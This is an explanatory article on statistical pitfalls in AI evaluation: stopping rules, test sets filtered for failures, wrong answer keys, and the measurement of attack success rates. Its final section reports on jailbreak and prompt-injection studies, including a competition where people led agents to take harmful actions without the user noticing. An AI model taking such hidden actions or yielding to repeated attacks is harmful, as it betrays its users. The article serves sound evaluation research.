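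More careful updating solves only part of the problem. Denrell also considers Bayesian learners, who start with an accurate description of how the true values vary and weight each new result correctly. Their estimates are correct on average across all learners. But when the distributions are normal and higher early estimates lead to more data, more than half of the learners still end up with estimates below the overall average. Learners whose estimates start above it collect more data, which can still move those estimates a long way, often to below the average. Estimates that start below it seldom rise above it because those learners collect less data.

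### Stopping at a failure

Now suppose a tester asks about one topic until the first failure and then reports the failure rate. If the failure comes on question N, the reported rate is 1/N. With a true rate of 10%, N is 10 on average, but the average of 1/N is much higher than 1/10. One run in ten fails on the first question and reports 100%, another 9% of runs fail on the second and report 50%, and so on. Adding up all the possibilities gives

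average reported rate = p log(1/p) / (1 − p)

where log is the natural logarithm. For p = 0.1 this is 0.1 × 2.303/0.9 = 0.256, so the tester reports about 26% on average. The bias formula gives the same answer. Longer runs now have lower observed rates, so the covariance is negative and the bias is positive.

In practice, testers eventually give up. If this tester stops after 20 questions even without a failure, about 12% of runs report a rate of zero. The other 88% report about 29% on average, and the average over all runs is still 25%. The procedure overestimates the failure rate on average but underestimates it in the runs that report zero, so the average bias is no reason to consider a topic reported at zero especially safe.

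Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020) warn about this mistake in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, using the example of a company that tests prototypes of an online service and stops early when one looks profitable enough. The company's revenue estimates are too high on average, but its estimates for the prototypes it rejects are too low.

Stopping when the results look convincing also causes more false alarms. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, point out that this habit, called peeking, invalidates ordinary confidence intervals. If a tester checks for a difference between two equally good systems five times at equal intervals, using the usual 5% threshold each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Arviv and colleagues recommend methods from clinical trials that keep the overall chance at 5% by setting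 a stricter threshold for each planned check.

A sequential test can control its false alarm rate and still exaggerate the difference between two arms. Shin and colleagues (2019) simulated such a test, which stopped when the first arm looked sufficiently better than the second. On average, the first arm's observed mean was too high and the second's was too low, whether or not the arms really differed.

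Another option is to stop when the estimate is precise enough. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that stops when the range of plausible scores is narrow enough or has almost stopped shrinking. To check it, Pilditch ran nine evaluations in full and recorded where the tool would have stopped. Stopping there would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

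This weakens the link between failures and stopping without removing it. Before a rare event first appears, the plausible range for its rate is narrow, so a lucky run of passes can end a test too soon. Pilditch mainly worries about missing a capability that a model rarely shows. When the estimated score is below 1%, the tool therefore treats the range as five times wider than it is and tests for longer. The same safeguard would help a tester looking for rare failures.

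### Reporting the worst topic

Reporting only the worst topic biases the result, even if the tester fixed the questions and the stopping point in advance. Suppose a test covers 20 topics with 50 questions each, and the system has a true failure rate of 10% on each topic. The standard error of each topic's observed rate, its typical distance from the true rate, is √(0.1 × 0.9/50), or 4.2 percentage points.

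The largest of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.87 on average. Under a normal approximation, the worst topic should therefore show a failure rate of about 10% + 1.87 × 4.2%, or 18%. An exact calculation gives 18.5%. The other 19 topics average about 9.6%, so the worst topic looks nearly twice as risky as the rest. The same selection effect makes results look too good when a developer submits many models and reports the best score.

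Each of the 20 estimates is unbiased on its own. If the tester had picked one topic before seeing the results, its observed failure rate would have been 10% on average. Picking the topic after seeing the results favours the one whose observed rate was highest by chance.

### How the rules combine

Most adaptive tests use more than one of these rules, and their combined effect can make the measured failure rate too high or too low. Suppose a tester asks one question on each of many topics, all with a true failure rate of 10%, and drops each topic where the system passes. The table compares three ways of handling the topics where it fails.

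| After a first failure | Topics reported | Average reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask ten more questions | All | 1.8% |
| Continue until the next failure | All | 3.5% |
| Continue until the next failure | Only those with a failure | 35% |

In the first row, nine topics in ten report a rate of zero. The remaining topics average 2 failures in 11 questions, or 18%, which brings the overall average to 1.8%. In the second row, the tester still asks ten further questions on average, but stopping at a failure raises the average for the followed-up topics from 18% to 35%. The overall average is still far below 10% because of the zeros. The third row leaves out the zeros, which changes the bias from downward to upward.

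Adding up the counts would again give the correct answer in the first two rows, but not in the third. For every 1,000 topics, the tester asks about 2,000 questions and sees about 200 failures. In the third row, the reported topics account for all 200 failures but only 1,100 of the questions, so the combined rate is 18%.

Bias can go in either direction, but the title of Nie and colleagues' paper mentions only negative bias. In 2019, Shin and colleagues called the title "misleading for practitioners", because the paper's theorem applies only when the arm and the number of pulls are fixed in advance.

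Both papers discuss lil'UCB, a method for finding the best arm. Nie and colleagues show that after any fixed number of pulls, each arm's average is too low. But lil'UCB normally stops when one arm has had a set multiple of the pulls given to all the others combined, and reports that arm. Shin and colleagues prove that the reported arm's average is too high in expectation. Their 2020 paper adds that an arm's average is too low when lil'UCB doesn't select it, so both errors exaggerate the gap between the selected arm and the others.

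These results are compatible because, as Nie and colleagues explain, the option that looks best varies from run to run, so its average can be too high even though each option's own average is too low. In the three-question example, topic A averages 9.55% and topic B 5.95%, but if the tester always reports the topic with the higher observed rate, the reported rate averages 15%. The objection therefore applies to the title, not the theorem. The upward bias probably matters more to readers of safety reports, because such reports tend to highlight the worst findings.

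The size of the downward bias depends on the selection rule. Under the simplest bandit rule, the tester always tests whichever topic looks worst so far, so a few lucky passes can lead them to drop a topic for good. When Nie and colleagues simulated this rule with two options, the average estimate was still 0.2 standard deviations too low after 1,000 draws.

Rules that keep returning to neglected topics do better. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, analysed upper confidence bound (UCB) rules. These rules add a bonus to each topic's observed failure rate and test the topic with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the topic gets more questions. When a single topic has the highest true failure rate, the bias in its observed rate is negligible. When several topics tie for the highest, including when all topics are equally risky, the bias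 is much larger relative to the standard error and shrinks very slowly with more data.

Even then, the bias may be small in absolute terms. For 20 equally risky topics and 1,000 questions in total, Wang and colleagues' formula gives a downward bias of 0.7 percentage points under the standard version of UCB. This figure is rough because the formula is exact only in the limit of very long tests. By comparison, reporting the worst of 20 topics added about 8 points.

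### When questions are not fresh draws

These calculations all assume that each new question on a topic is an independent draw with the same chance of failure. Shin and colleagues picture a table filled in before the test begins, with one column of results for each topic. The tester decides how far down each column to read, but these decisions don't change the entries.

AI testers often break this assumption by building new questions from old failures. In *CART*, the model that writes the tests receives recent results in the chosen category, including excerpts from the target's responses and the judge's reasons. It has to vary features such as the setting and format, but the tests are still related. In the experiments on AI agents, malicious tool registration proved to be a productive weakness, so the program used more of its remaining budget on variants of it.

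Suppose the tester in the first row of the last table follows up each failure with ten variants of the failed question, and 60% of the variants fail. For every 1,000 topics, the tester sees 100 initial failures and 600 more among the 1,000 variants. The combined rate is 700 out of 2,000, or 35%, although only 10% of ordinary questions fail. Adding up the counts no longer gives the ordinary failure rate, because the follow-up questions come from a different population. The theorems about the direction of the bias don't apply either.

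The assumption also fails when the questions are turns in one conversation, or when a developer fixes the system after each failure, so that later questions go to a different system. Repeating a question to a system that always gives the same answer increases the number of samples without adding information.

The stopping methods above have similar requirements. Arviv and colleagues assume independent observations. Pilditch requires that the order of results within a group carry no information, and recommends shuffling the questions because the tool may stop before reaching the hard ones if the easy ones come first.

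A tester can choose topics adaptively and still satisfy the assumption, but must draw each question at random from a fixed pool for the chosen topic, use a new session each time, and keep the system unchanged throughout. The bias formula then applies, and the tester can also use corrections based on the known selection rule, such as weighting or conditional likelihood.

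## Test sets built from the items a model failed

Once models get nearly everything right on an old test, testers often want to build a harder one from the questions the models still get wrong. Some of those questions are hard. Others are included because the model was unlucky, the answer key is wrong, or that particular model has an unusual weakness.

### How testers build these sets

Adversarial filtering starts from existing items and removes those that a reference model answers correctly. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only photographs from the web that the image classifier ResNet-50 got wrong.

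A more elaborate method, AFLite, uses the reference model to turn each item into a list of numbers. It trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data to predict the answers from those numbers, then removes the items that enough of the classifiers get right. It repeats this until few such items remain.

In model-in-the-loop collection, people write new items and see immediately whether a model answers them correctly. ANLI, a 2020 dataset, used this method for a task in which a model decides whether one statement follows from another. Contributors wrote the first round of items against BERT-Large and the next two rounds against RoBERTa-Large.

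The best-known recent example is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote questions for it and competed for $500,000 in prizes. Before submitting a question, each contributor had to try it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more models if it had no image. They could submit a question with a short exact answer only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

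### Failures that disappear on a retest

Suppose a system has a 20% chance of failing any question, purely at random. A tester asks 1,000 questions once and keeps the 200 that the system fails. The recorded failure rate on these questions is 100%, but if the tester asks them again, the system will fail only about 40 of them, or 20%. This is regression to the mean, and it happens because the bad luck that put these questions in the set does not carry over to the next attempt.

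A developer who changes the system between the two runs may conclude that the change fixed 80% of the failures, even if the change had no effect. Running the old version again alongside the new one would reveal the mistake, because the old version's score would rise just as much.

Most systems have persistent weaknesses too. If a system always fails 100 of the 1,000 questions and has a 10% chance of failing each of the other 900, the first run produces 190 failures, and 57% of them recur on a retest. Keeping only the questions that the system fails both times leaves 109, and the system fails 93% of those on a third attempt.

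Most failures on Humanity's Last Exam were repeatable. When Phan and colleagues ran the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. They attribute the nonzero scores to randomness in the models' answers, including lucky guesses, and warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The exam could also include multiple-choice questions that one model had answered correctly, which may have raised the scores.

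A repeatable failure doesn't prove that a question is hard. If the answer key is wrong, a system that always gives the right answer will fail the question every time.

### Wrong answer keys

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 questions in a pool have wrong answer keys, and a model never gives the wrong answer listed in the key. If the model correctly answers 80% of the other 9,500 questions, it fails 1,900 of them. It is also marked wrong on all 500 questions with wrong keys, so these make up 21% of its apparent failures. This share grows quickly as the model improves.

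| Accuracy on sound questions | Real failures | Key errors | Key errors as a share of apparent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,900 | 500 | 21% |
| 95% | 475 | 500 | 51% |
| 99% | 95 | 500 | 84% |

A test set made from the failures in the last row would consist mostly of items with wrong answer keys, so a perfect model would score 16% on it. Using a stronger reference model to make the test harder also adds more of these items, unless someone checks the keys.

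Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set. Two research groups had already had people recheck the labels, and the more thorough check found that 11.1% of the originals were wrong. Guo ran 66 image classifiers on the set. Labels were wrong for 28% of the images that one ResNet-50 classifier failed and for 61% of the 1,892 images that all 66 failed.

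Only 11% of the images in this last group were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier could name, which is what someone building a hard test would want. Most of the other correctly labelled images showed several objects. The failures were also highly repeatable, as the classifiers almost never predicted the original label on new random crops of the images.

Guo summarises the process in a formula:

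share of wrong labels among kept items = π × c / f

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the whole pool, c is the share of wrongly labelled items that the filter keeps, and f is the share of all items that it keeps. In the example above, c is 1 because the model never matches a wrong key. In Guo's data, c is about 0.2 for the strictest filter, so most of the wrong labels matched at least one classifier's prediction, perhaps because the classifiers had learned from training labels with similar mistakes. The filter still kept wrongly labelled images about 12 times as often as correctly labelled ones.

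Filtering also favours questions on which people disagree. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied AFLite to four language datasets, using 18 different reference models. For two of the datasets, they had the individual judgments of the five people who labelled each item. The stronger the reference model, the less these people agreed about the items that remained after filtering. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest that a test could use such items by asking models to predict how human answers divide, instead of scoring the models against the majority answer.

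When people write the items, their judgments can add to the problem. Bowman, one of Phang's co-authors, notes in the talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks* that common model-in-the-loop tools make it easy to accidentally decide borderline cases against the model.

Careful checking after filtering can keep errors from building up. For ImageNet-A, people selected clear pictures of single objects from the images that ResNet-50 failed. Guo's audit found that about 10% of the labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. But in ImageNet-Hard, another filtered set, 32% of the ImageNet pictures had no correct answer in the key, although its creators had removed 2,280 images with debatable labels.

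The same effect makes shared failures a good way to find errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in language models, checked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly, found two wrong answer keys, and corrected them before analysing the results. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a statistical model of ability and difficulty to flag suspicious items. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

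However, checking only the items that models failed misses wrong answer keys that models happen to match. These errors raise scores, so correcting only the errors that lower scores will make the models look better than they are.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Model-in-the-loop collection lets wrong answer keys through in the same way. A contributor who had the wrong answer to a question could easily pass the difficulty check, because a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys that no model matched, they would have made up 3,500 (27%) of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers.

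The human review was not designed to catch every error. Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a question's full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. After the release, Phan and colleagues offered rewards for reported errors and had students solve a sample of the questions in full.

The research lab FutureHouse concluded that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had answers that conflicted with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Phan and colleagues reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. This figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question, so part of the gap comes from how the two groups counted. Phan and colleagues estimate 15.4% for the whole public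 exam. They also argue that some objections were mistaken, because a reviewer might not know of a decades-old paper that settles the question.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions fixed only the notation or the explanation, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers. One question with a wrong key describes a language model checking text drafted by an identical copy of itself. The model accepts each word with a probability based on the probabilities the two models assign to it. According to the key, it would accept less than 100% of the words because of small numerical differences between computations. The correct theoretical answer is exactly 100%, so a tested model that understood the method would have been marked wrong.

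The table shows how the corrections changed four models' scores on the text-only questions. The last two columns cover only items whose question or answer Zhai and colleagues changed.

| Model | All items, original | All items, corrected | Changed items, original | Changed items, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
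| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |

The errors made the models look much less able but hardly affected their ranking. All seven models with published scores kept their order, apart from two that had been tied, though the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank from about 16 points to 12. Similarly, Guo found that correcting the labels in ImageNet-Hard moved the top ten models by at most two places.

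Some of the gain may come from the correction process. Zhai and colleagues had leading models answer each question eight times, used the results to help find errors, and used models' suggestions when making repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but closer checking of questions where models disagree with the answer key will tend to find errors that lower models' scores.

Wrong answer keys also make models look overconfident. On Humanity's Last Exam, models give a confidence level with each answer, and calibration error measures how far this confidence is from their accuracy. On the changed items, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28% after the corrections.

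Filtering can have the same effect even if every answer key is correct. If a model reports 80% confidence in each of 1,000 answers and gets 800 right, its confidence matches its accuracy. On the 200 questions it got wrong, its confidence is still 80% but its accuracy is zero. Phan and colleagues interpret the high calibration errors on their exam as a failure to recognise difficult questions. For the models used to filter the questions, at least part of the error comes from the selection.

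### False patterns among the failures

Question features that are unrelated in the original pool can also be correlated in a set of failures. This is selection on a common effect, as in the example of the selective school. Suppose 20% of questions are long, 20% contain a double negative, and the two features are independent. A system fails every question with at least one of these features and passes the rest.

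| In a pool of 1,000 questions | Double negative | No double negative |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 40 fail | 160 fail |
| Short | 160 fail | 640 pass |

In the whole pool, 20% of long questions and 20% of short questions contain a double negative. If a tester keeps only the 360 failures, 20% of the long questions still contain one, but so does every short question. The correlation between being long and containing a double negative goes from 0 to −0.8. The filter caused this by removing the short questions without double negatives, which makes it look as if long questions rarely contain them.

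The false pattern can carry over to a new system. Suppose a later model has no trouble with double negatives but still fails every long question. On the filtered set, it fails 40 of the 200 questions with a double negative (20%) and all 160 of those without one (100%). Its developers might conclude that double negatives help it. In the original pool, the model fails 20% of questions whether or not they contain a double negative. The difference appears in the filtered set because every question there without a double negative is long.

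A wrong answer key is also enough to make a model appear to fail, so it can produce the same kind of pattern. A sound question gets into the set only if it is hard for the reference model, but a question with a wrong key can get in however easy it is. The questions with wrong keys will therefore tend to be easier than the sound ones, and a reader may conclude that the model has strange lapses on simple questions. For 71% of the images that all 66 of Guo's classifiers "failed", at least one classifier had named something in the picture.

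### Why the reference model comes last

Suppose three models each answer 800 of the same 1,000 questions correctly, and a tester builds a new test from the 200 questions that model X failed. If X always gives the same answers, it scores zero. Model Y's failures are unrelated to X's, so it fails 40 of the 200 and scores 80%. Model Z is a modified version of X and shares 150 of its failures, so it scores 25%. If the tester had used Y's failures instead, Y would have come last, even though all three models are equally accurate on the original questions.

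Bowman calls such results ranking artifacts, meaning predictable patterns in the rankings that do not reflect ability. He points out that the method can give a score of zero to any system or person that makes any mistakes or debatable judgments. A low score on such a test therefore does not show that a model is bad at the task.

Phang and colleagues ranked the 18 models on each full dataset, then again after filtering with each reference model. When a model was tested on a dataset filtered with the same underlying model, it nearly always fell in the ranking, usually by several places, and it never rose. The order of the other models also varied with the choice of reference model.

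Chance may explain part of this instability. On MNLI, one of the four datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest reference model, none scored above 45%, and guessing gives about 33%. With scores this close, a few lucky answers can change a model's rank. Phang and colleagues accept this as one explanation, but chance would not make models fall so consistently on tests filtered with the model they are built on.

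They found signs of the same penalty in ANLI. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the two rounds that contributors had written to fool it, while most other models scored near chance.

Filtering against several models, as in Humanity's Last Exam, spreads the penalty among them. That exam's first results show no clear artefact. Grok 2, which was not used in the filtering, scored 3.0%, about the same as the models that were. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, also not used, scored 8.5% and 13.4% on the text-only questions, compared with 7.8% for o1. These scores alone don't show whether those two models were better or o1 lost points because contributors had kept questions that it failed. Requiring more models to fail a question also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys.

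### Working back to the original questions

Testers can sometimes use a harder test to estimate how a model would do on the original pool. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, propose measuring accuracy at each level of difficulty, then averaging the results weighted by each level's share of the original pool. If a model scores 95% on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, it scores 67.5% on a test with equal numbers of each. If the original pool was 80% easy, the estimate for that pool is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%.

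This requires the hard questions in the new test to be typical of the hard questions in the original pool. It works if a tester adds hard questions at random from that pool, with difficulty measured on earlier models, but not if contributors wrote questions to exploit one model's weaknesses, because those are a different kind of hard question. A set that contains only failures may also have no easy questions from which to estimate the 95%.

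### What the sets are good for

The case for ANLI and for Dynabench, a 2021 platform for continuous model-in-the-loop collection, is that old tests had stopped being informative. In the study by Phang and colleagues, the six best models on MNLI scored within 1.2 points of one another. On the later rounds of ANLI, the largest DeBERTa models scored above chance, but most of the others did not.

Humanity's Last Exam also distinguished between models that older tests could not separate. Leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU. The version of the paper published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports scores on the new exam of 25.3% for GPT-5 and 7.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Neither model was available when the questions were filtered, so the gap between them is better evidence of a difference in ability than a comparison with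 GPT-4o, which was used in the filtering.

Bowman replies that making a test harder does not make it more representative of the task. He considers the method "unfixably broken" for building benchmarks, and worries that people will read low scores as evidence that AI systems are weak. Those people may then stop trusting researchers' assessments of what systems can do, or fail to prepare for more capable ones. Phang and colleagues think such tests can still be viable if researchers evaluate many models and do not use the reference model's own score to judge how hard the test is.

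It is easier to check whether these tests reveal real weaknesses when people answer the same questions. Sung, Gor and colleagues' *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* proposes a score that is high when skilled people are more likely than skilled models to answer correctly. The score falls when human experts disagree, since the question may be ambiguous, and rises when a question separates stronger from weaker test takers. Two of four datasets meant to be hard for models had negative scores because the models did better than the people. A third, TrickMe, was still harder for models than for people, but much less so than in 2020. Testers may therefore learn little about newer models even from a real weakness in older ones.

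Several uses of these test sets don't depend on the overall score. A single failure is informative by itself if its answer key has been verified, as with an audit transcript. Developers can also use saved failures to check whether a new version fixes specific problems, if they also rerun the old version. Bowman sees promise in using the sets to compare the robustness of a known group of models, and as training data. However, Phang and colleagues cite evidence that training on them can make models worse on unrelated material.

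Bowman recommends using a model's failures to identify kinds of language that a better test should cover, then paying careful workers to collect a representative sample of each kind and checking every item thoroughly. This is slower, but he argues that the resulting tests can be fairly small.

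## Comparing systems by attack success rate

Red teams also search for failures, but they usually report how often the search succeeded instead of saving the failed items as a new test. A red team starts with a list of goals, which are unwanted behaviours such as writing a fake news story, and tries one or more times to make the system do each. A judge, which may be a person, a set of rules or another model, decides whether any try succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of goals on which at least one try succeeded. Developers and researchers use it to argue that one system is safer than another, or safer than its own previous version.

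### What the rate depends on

An attack success rate measures a combination of system, procedure and judge. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats that combination as a single unit. It also gives the number of tries with the result, using ASR@1 for the attack success rate with one try per goal and ASR@N for the rate with N tries.

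*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures attack success per attempt rather than per goal. In the public competition it describes, 464 people tried to make AI agents take harmful actions without the user noticing. They succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But they made about 12,000 attempts on Opus across 37 scenarios, and succeeded at least once in 13 of those scenarios. Counted by scenario, the success rate is 35% for Opus and 100% for Gemini.

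### Persistence

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 1%, that chance is about 10% for 10 tries and 98% for 392. A tester who gives one system 10 tries per goal and an identical system 100 would therefore report attack success rates of about 10% and 63%. The number of tries can easily differ like this when the tester reacts to the outputs, because an answer that looks close to a success is a good reason to keep trying.

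Stopping at the first success inflates a failure rate per question, but it does not distort the attack success rate if every goal has the same maximum number of tries. After one success the goal counts as met, and further tries could not change that.

Systems with the same single-try rate can also respond very differently to persistence. All three systems in this table have an ASR@1 of 1%.

| Tries per goal | 1% chance on every goal | 2% chance on half the goals, none on the rest | Certain success on 1 goal in 100, none on the rest |
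|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 1% |
| 392 | 98% | 50% | 1% |

The order of two systems can reverse as the number of tries grows. If the third system always failed on 5 goals in 100 instead of 1, its attack success rate would be five times the first system's on a single try, but far lower after 100 tries.

Researchers have found such reversals between red-team procedures. In *Fair ASR* (2026), TAP succeeded more often than Best-of-N with five calls to the tested model (60.5% to 43.5%), but less often with a hundred (91.5% to 96.0%). Feng and colleagues saw one procedure overtake another within 15 tries on GPT-4.1-mini.

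Feng and colleagues also show how to predict the attack success rate for many tries from results with fewer tries. They assume the chance of success per try varies across goals according to a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The share of goals still unmet after N tries is then proportional to N^−α when N is large. If α is 0.3 and 40% of goals remain unmet after 100 tries, about 20% should remain unmet after 1,000, because 10^−0.3 is about 0.5.

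They tested this on 12 combinations of procedure, system and judge. With 100 tries per goal, their predictions of ASR@1000 were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. Putting each goal's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ gave an average error of 12 points. That simpler method treats a goal with no successes in 100 tries as impossible, so it tends to predict too low a rate.

*Fair ASR* recommends publishing the whole curve of success against number of calls. *MT-JailBench* (2026) similarly notes that, in conversations, some procedures depend heavily on how much searching the tester allows and others hardly at all. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses survival analysis, a method from medicine, and treats the number of tries before the first success as the outcome. A tester who gave two systems different numbers of tries can at least compare the parts of their curves that overlap.

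### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions that together justify comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, means that the target quantities are comparable. Comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another would violate this condition, however large the trial. The second, measurement validity, means that each rate measures its target quantity.

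Their main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own procedure and 0.31 for an established rival, both against the chat model Llama 2 13B. The paper allowed its own procedure 392 answers per goal and the rival only one. A procedure with a 1% chance of success per answer would reach 98% with 392 answers, so the published rates cannot show which procedure is better.

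Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repetition alone could raise the success rate. They took 160 requests from another group's comparison of 17 procedures and sent each one unmodified to Llama 2 7B, an older model, 50 times. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The other group had reported 31% with a single try. The best of the 17 procedures had reached 88%, and most had stayed below 60%. The two groups used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

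Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many of the supposedly harmful requests were innocuous, including one for tips on using adult dating apps, so the 83% is not the rate at which the model gave dangerous help. Of the ten requests about political activities, they found only one where complying would clearly break the relevant usage policy. The list therefore fails the second condition when used to measure safety.

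Comparisons between topics also need requests matched for difficulty or drawn from real use, because any fixed list may include milder requests for some topics than for others.

### How search collects the judge's mistakes

Even with one try per goal, errors by the judge can create a difference between equally safe systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula

apparent rate = (share of real successes caught) × (true rate) + (false alarm rate) × (1 − true rate).

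In their example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers, but the apparent rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge catches 90% of real successes on the first system and counts 30% of failed attacks as successes, while on the second system those figures are 76% and 16%.

False alarms matter much more when the tester keeps trying. Suppose a system is wholly safe and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers. After 100 independent tries per goal, the apparent attack success rate is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real failures with a 1% chance per try would give the same rate, so the rate alone cannot distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one. If the judge's mistakes were concentrated on a few goals, the rate would be lower, as in the table above.

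Now suppose the system misbehaves on 0.1% of tries and the judge catches every case. After 100 tries, the true success rate is 9.5%, but the apparent rate is 67%. The first flagged answer is a real success only one time in eleven.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that this happens in practice. In the study, people labeled 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, from five procedures and four models. They considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. On the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, the Best-of-N procedure, which can make up to 10,000 tries per goal, had the highest apparent success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

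On a balanced sample of the labelled answers, four other judges did little better than chance. The sample contains only answers that the first judge had already flagged. It leaves out the plain refusals that most judges would classify correctly, so it exaggerates how often judges err on ordinary output. But a search reports flagged answers, so errors on those answers are the ones that matter for an attack success rate.

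*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects the apparent rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. In the example above, this gives 67% × 1/11, or 6%, which is below the true 9.5% because some goals whose first flagged answer is a mistake would produce a real success later. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers per goal instead of stopping at the first.

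*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated sampling was often less affected by false alarms than a single try, because most runs contained several harmful answers. The two findings are compatible. If a system complies often, at least one of many flagged answers is probably real. Repeated sampling is least trustworthy for the safest systems, because they almost never comply and most of their flagged answers are mistakes.

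### Different judges, different winners

The choice of judge can also change which system looks more robust. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) applied eight automated judges to the same set of answers from two models. The table shows the results for one red-team procedure and 520 requests per model.

| Evaluator | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
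| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |

According to the human labels, 26 attacks on Llama-3 succeeded. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of them, mostly answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation, which has no category for misinformation, flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that humans had not labeled as successes. Nearly all of these were refusals, typically of requests about bombs or other weapons. The missed successes made Llama-3 look safer under the HarmBench classifier, while the false alarms made it look more dangerous under OpenAI Moderation.

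The other six evaluators put the two models within a point of each other, and the HarmBench difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The human labels came from one person. Still, a researcher who used only one of the two evaluators that disagreed could have published either ranking, depending on which one they chose.

Some of the disagreement is about what harm means. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five developed their own. The success rate also depends on the scoring cutoff. When a judge rated answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

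### Prompts found against another system

A developer may save the prompts that worked against one system and run them on others. Every system then gets the same test, but the first system is at a disadvantage because the developer kept only prompts that had worked against it. A reference model is at the same disadvantage when a test set is built from its failures.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) ran a separate automated search for attack prompts against each of four generations of Google's Gemma models, then tested the resulting prompts on the other three. The prompts succeeded 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on the generation they were developed against, but only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on the others.

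| Prompts | Success on Gemma 3 | Success on Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, no search | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Found against Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 2.4% |
| Found against Gemma 4 | between 4.5% and 6.7% | 12.3% |

Gemma 4 looks safer than Gemma 3 on the fixed list and much safer on Gemma 3's prompts, but less safe on its own prompts. When the search targets each model separately, Gemma 4 again looks safer, by 12.3% to 33.7%. The study is small, with three searches per model, and a larger judge confirmed only 74% of the "harmful" labels it checked.

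The last row also depends on the definition of success. Mitra originally counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success. By that measure, prompts from other generations succeed 44% to 46% of the time on Gemma 3, compared with 34% for Gemma 4 on its own prompts, so Gemma 4 looks safer in every row. Most of the additional successes were answers the judge did not consider harmful.

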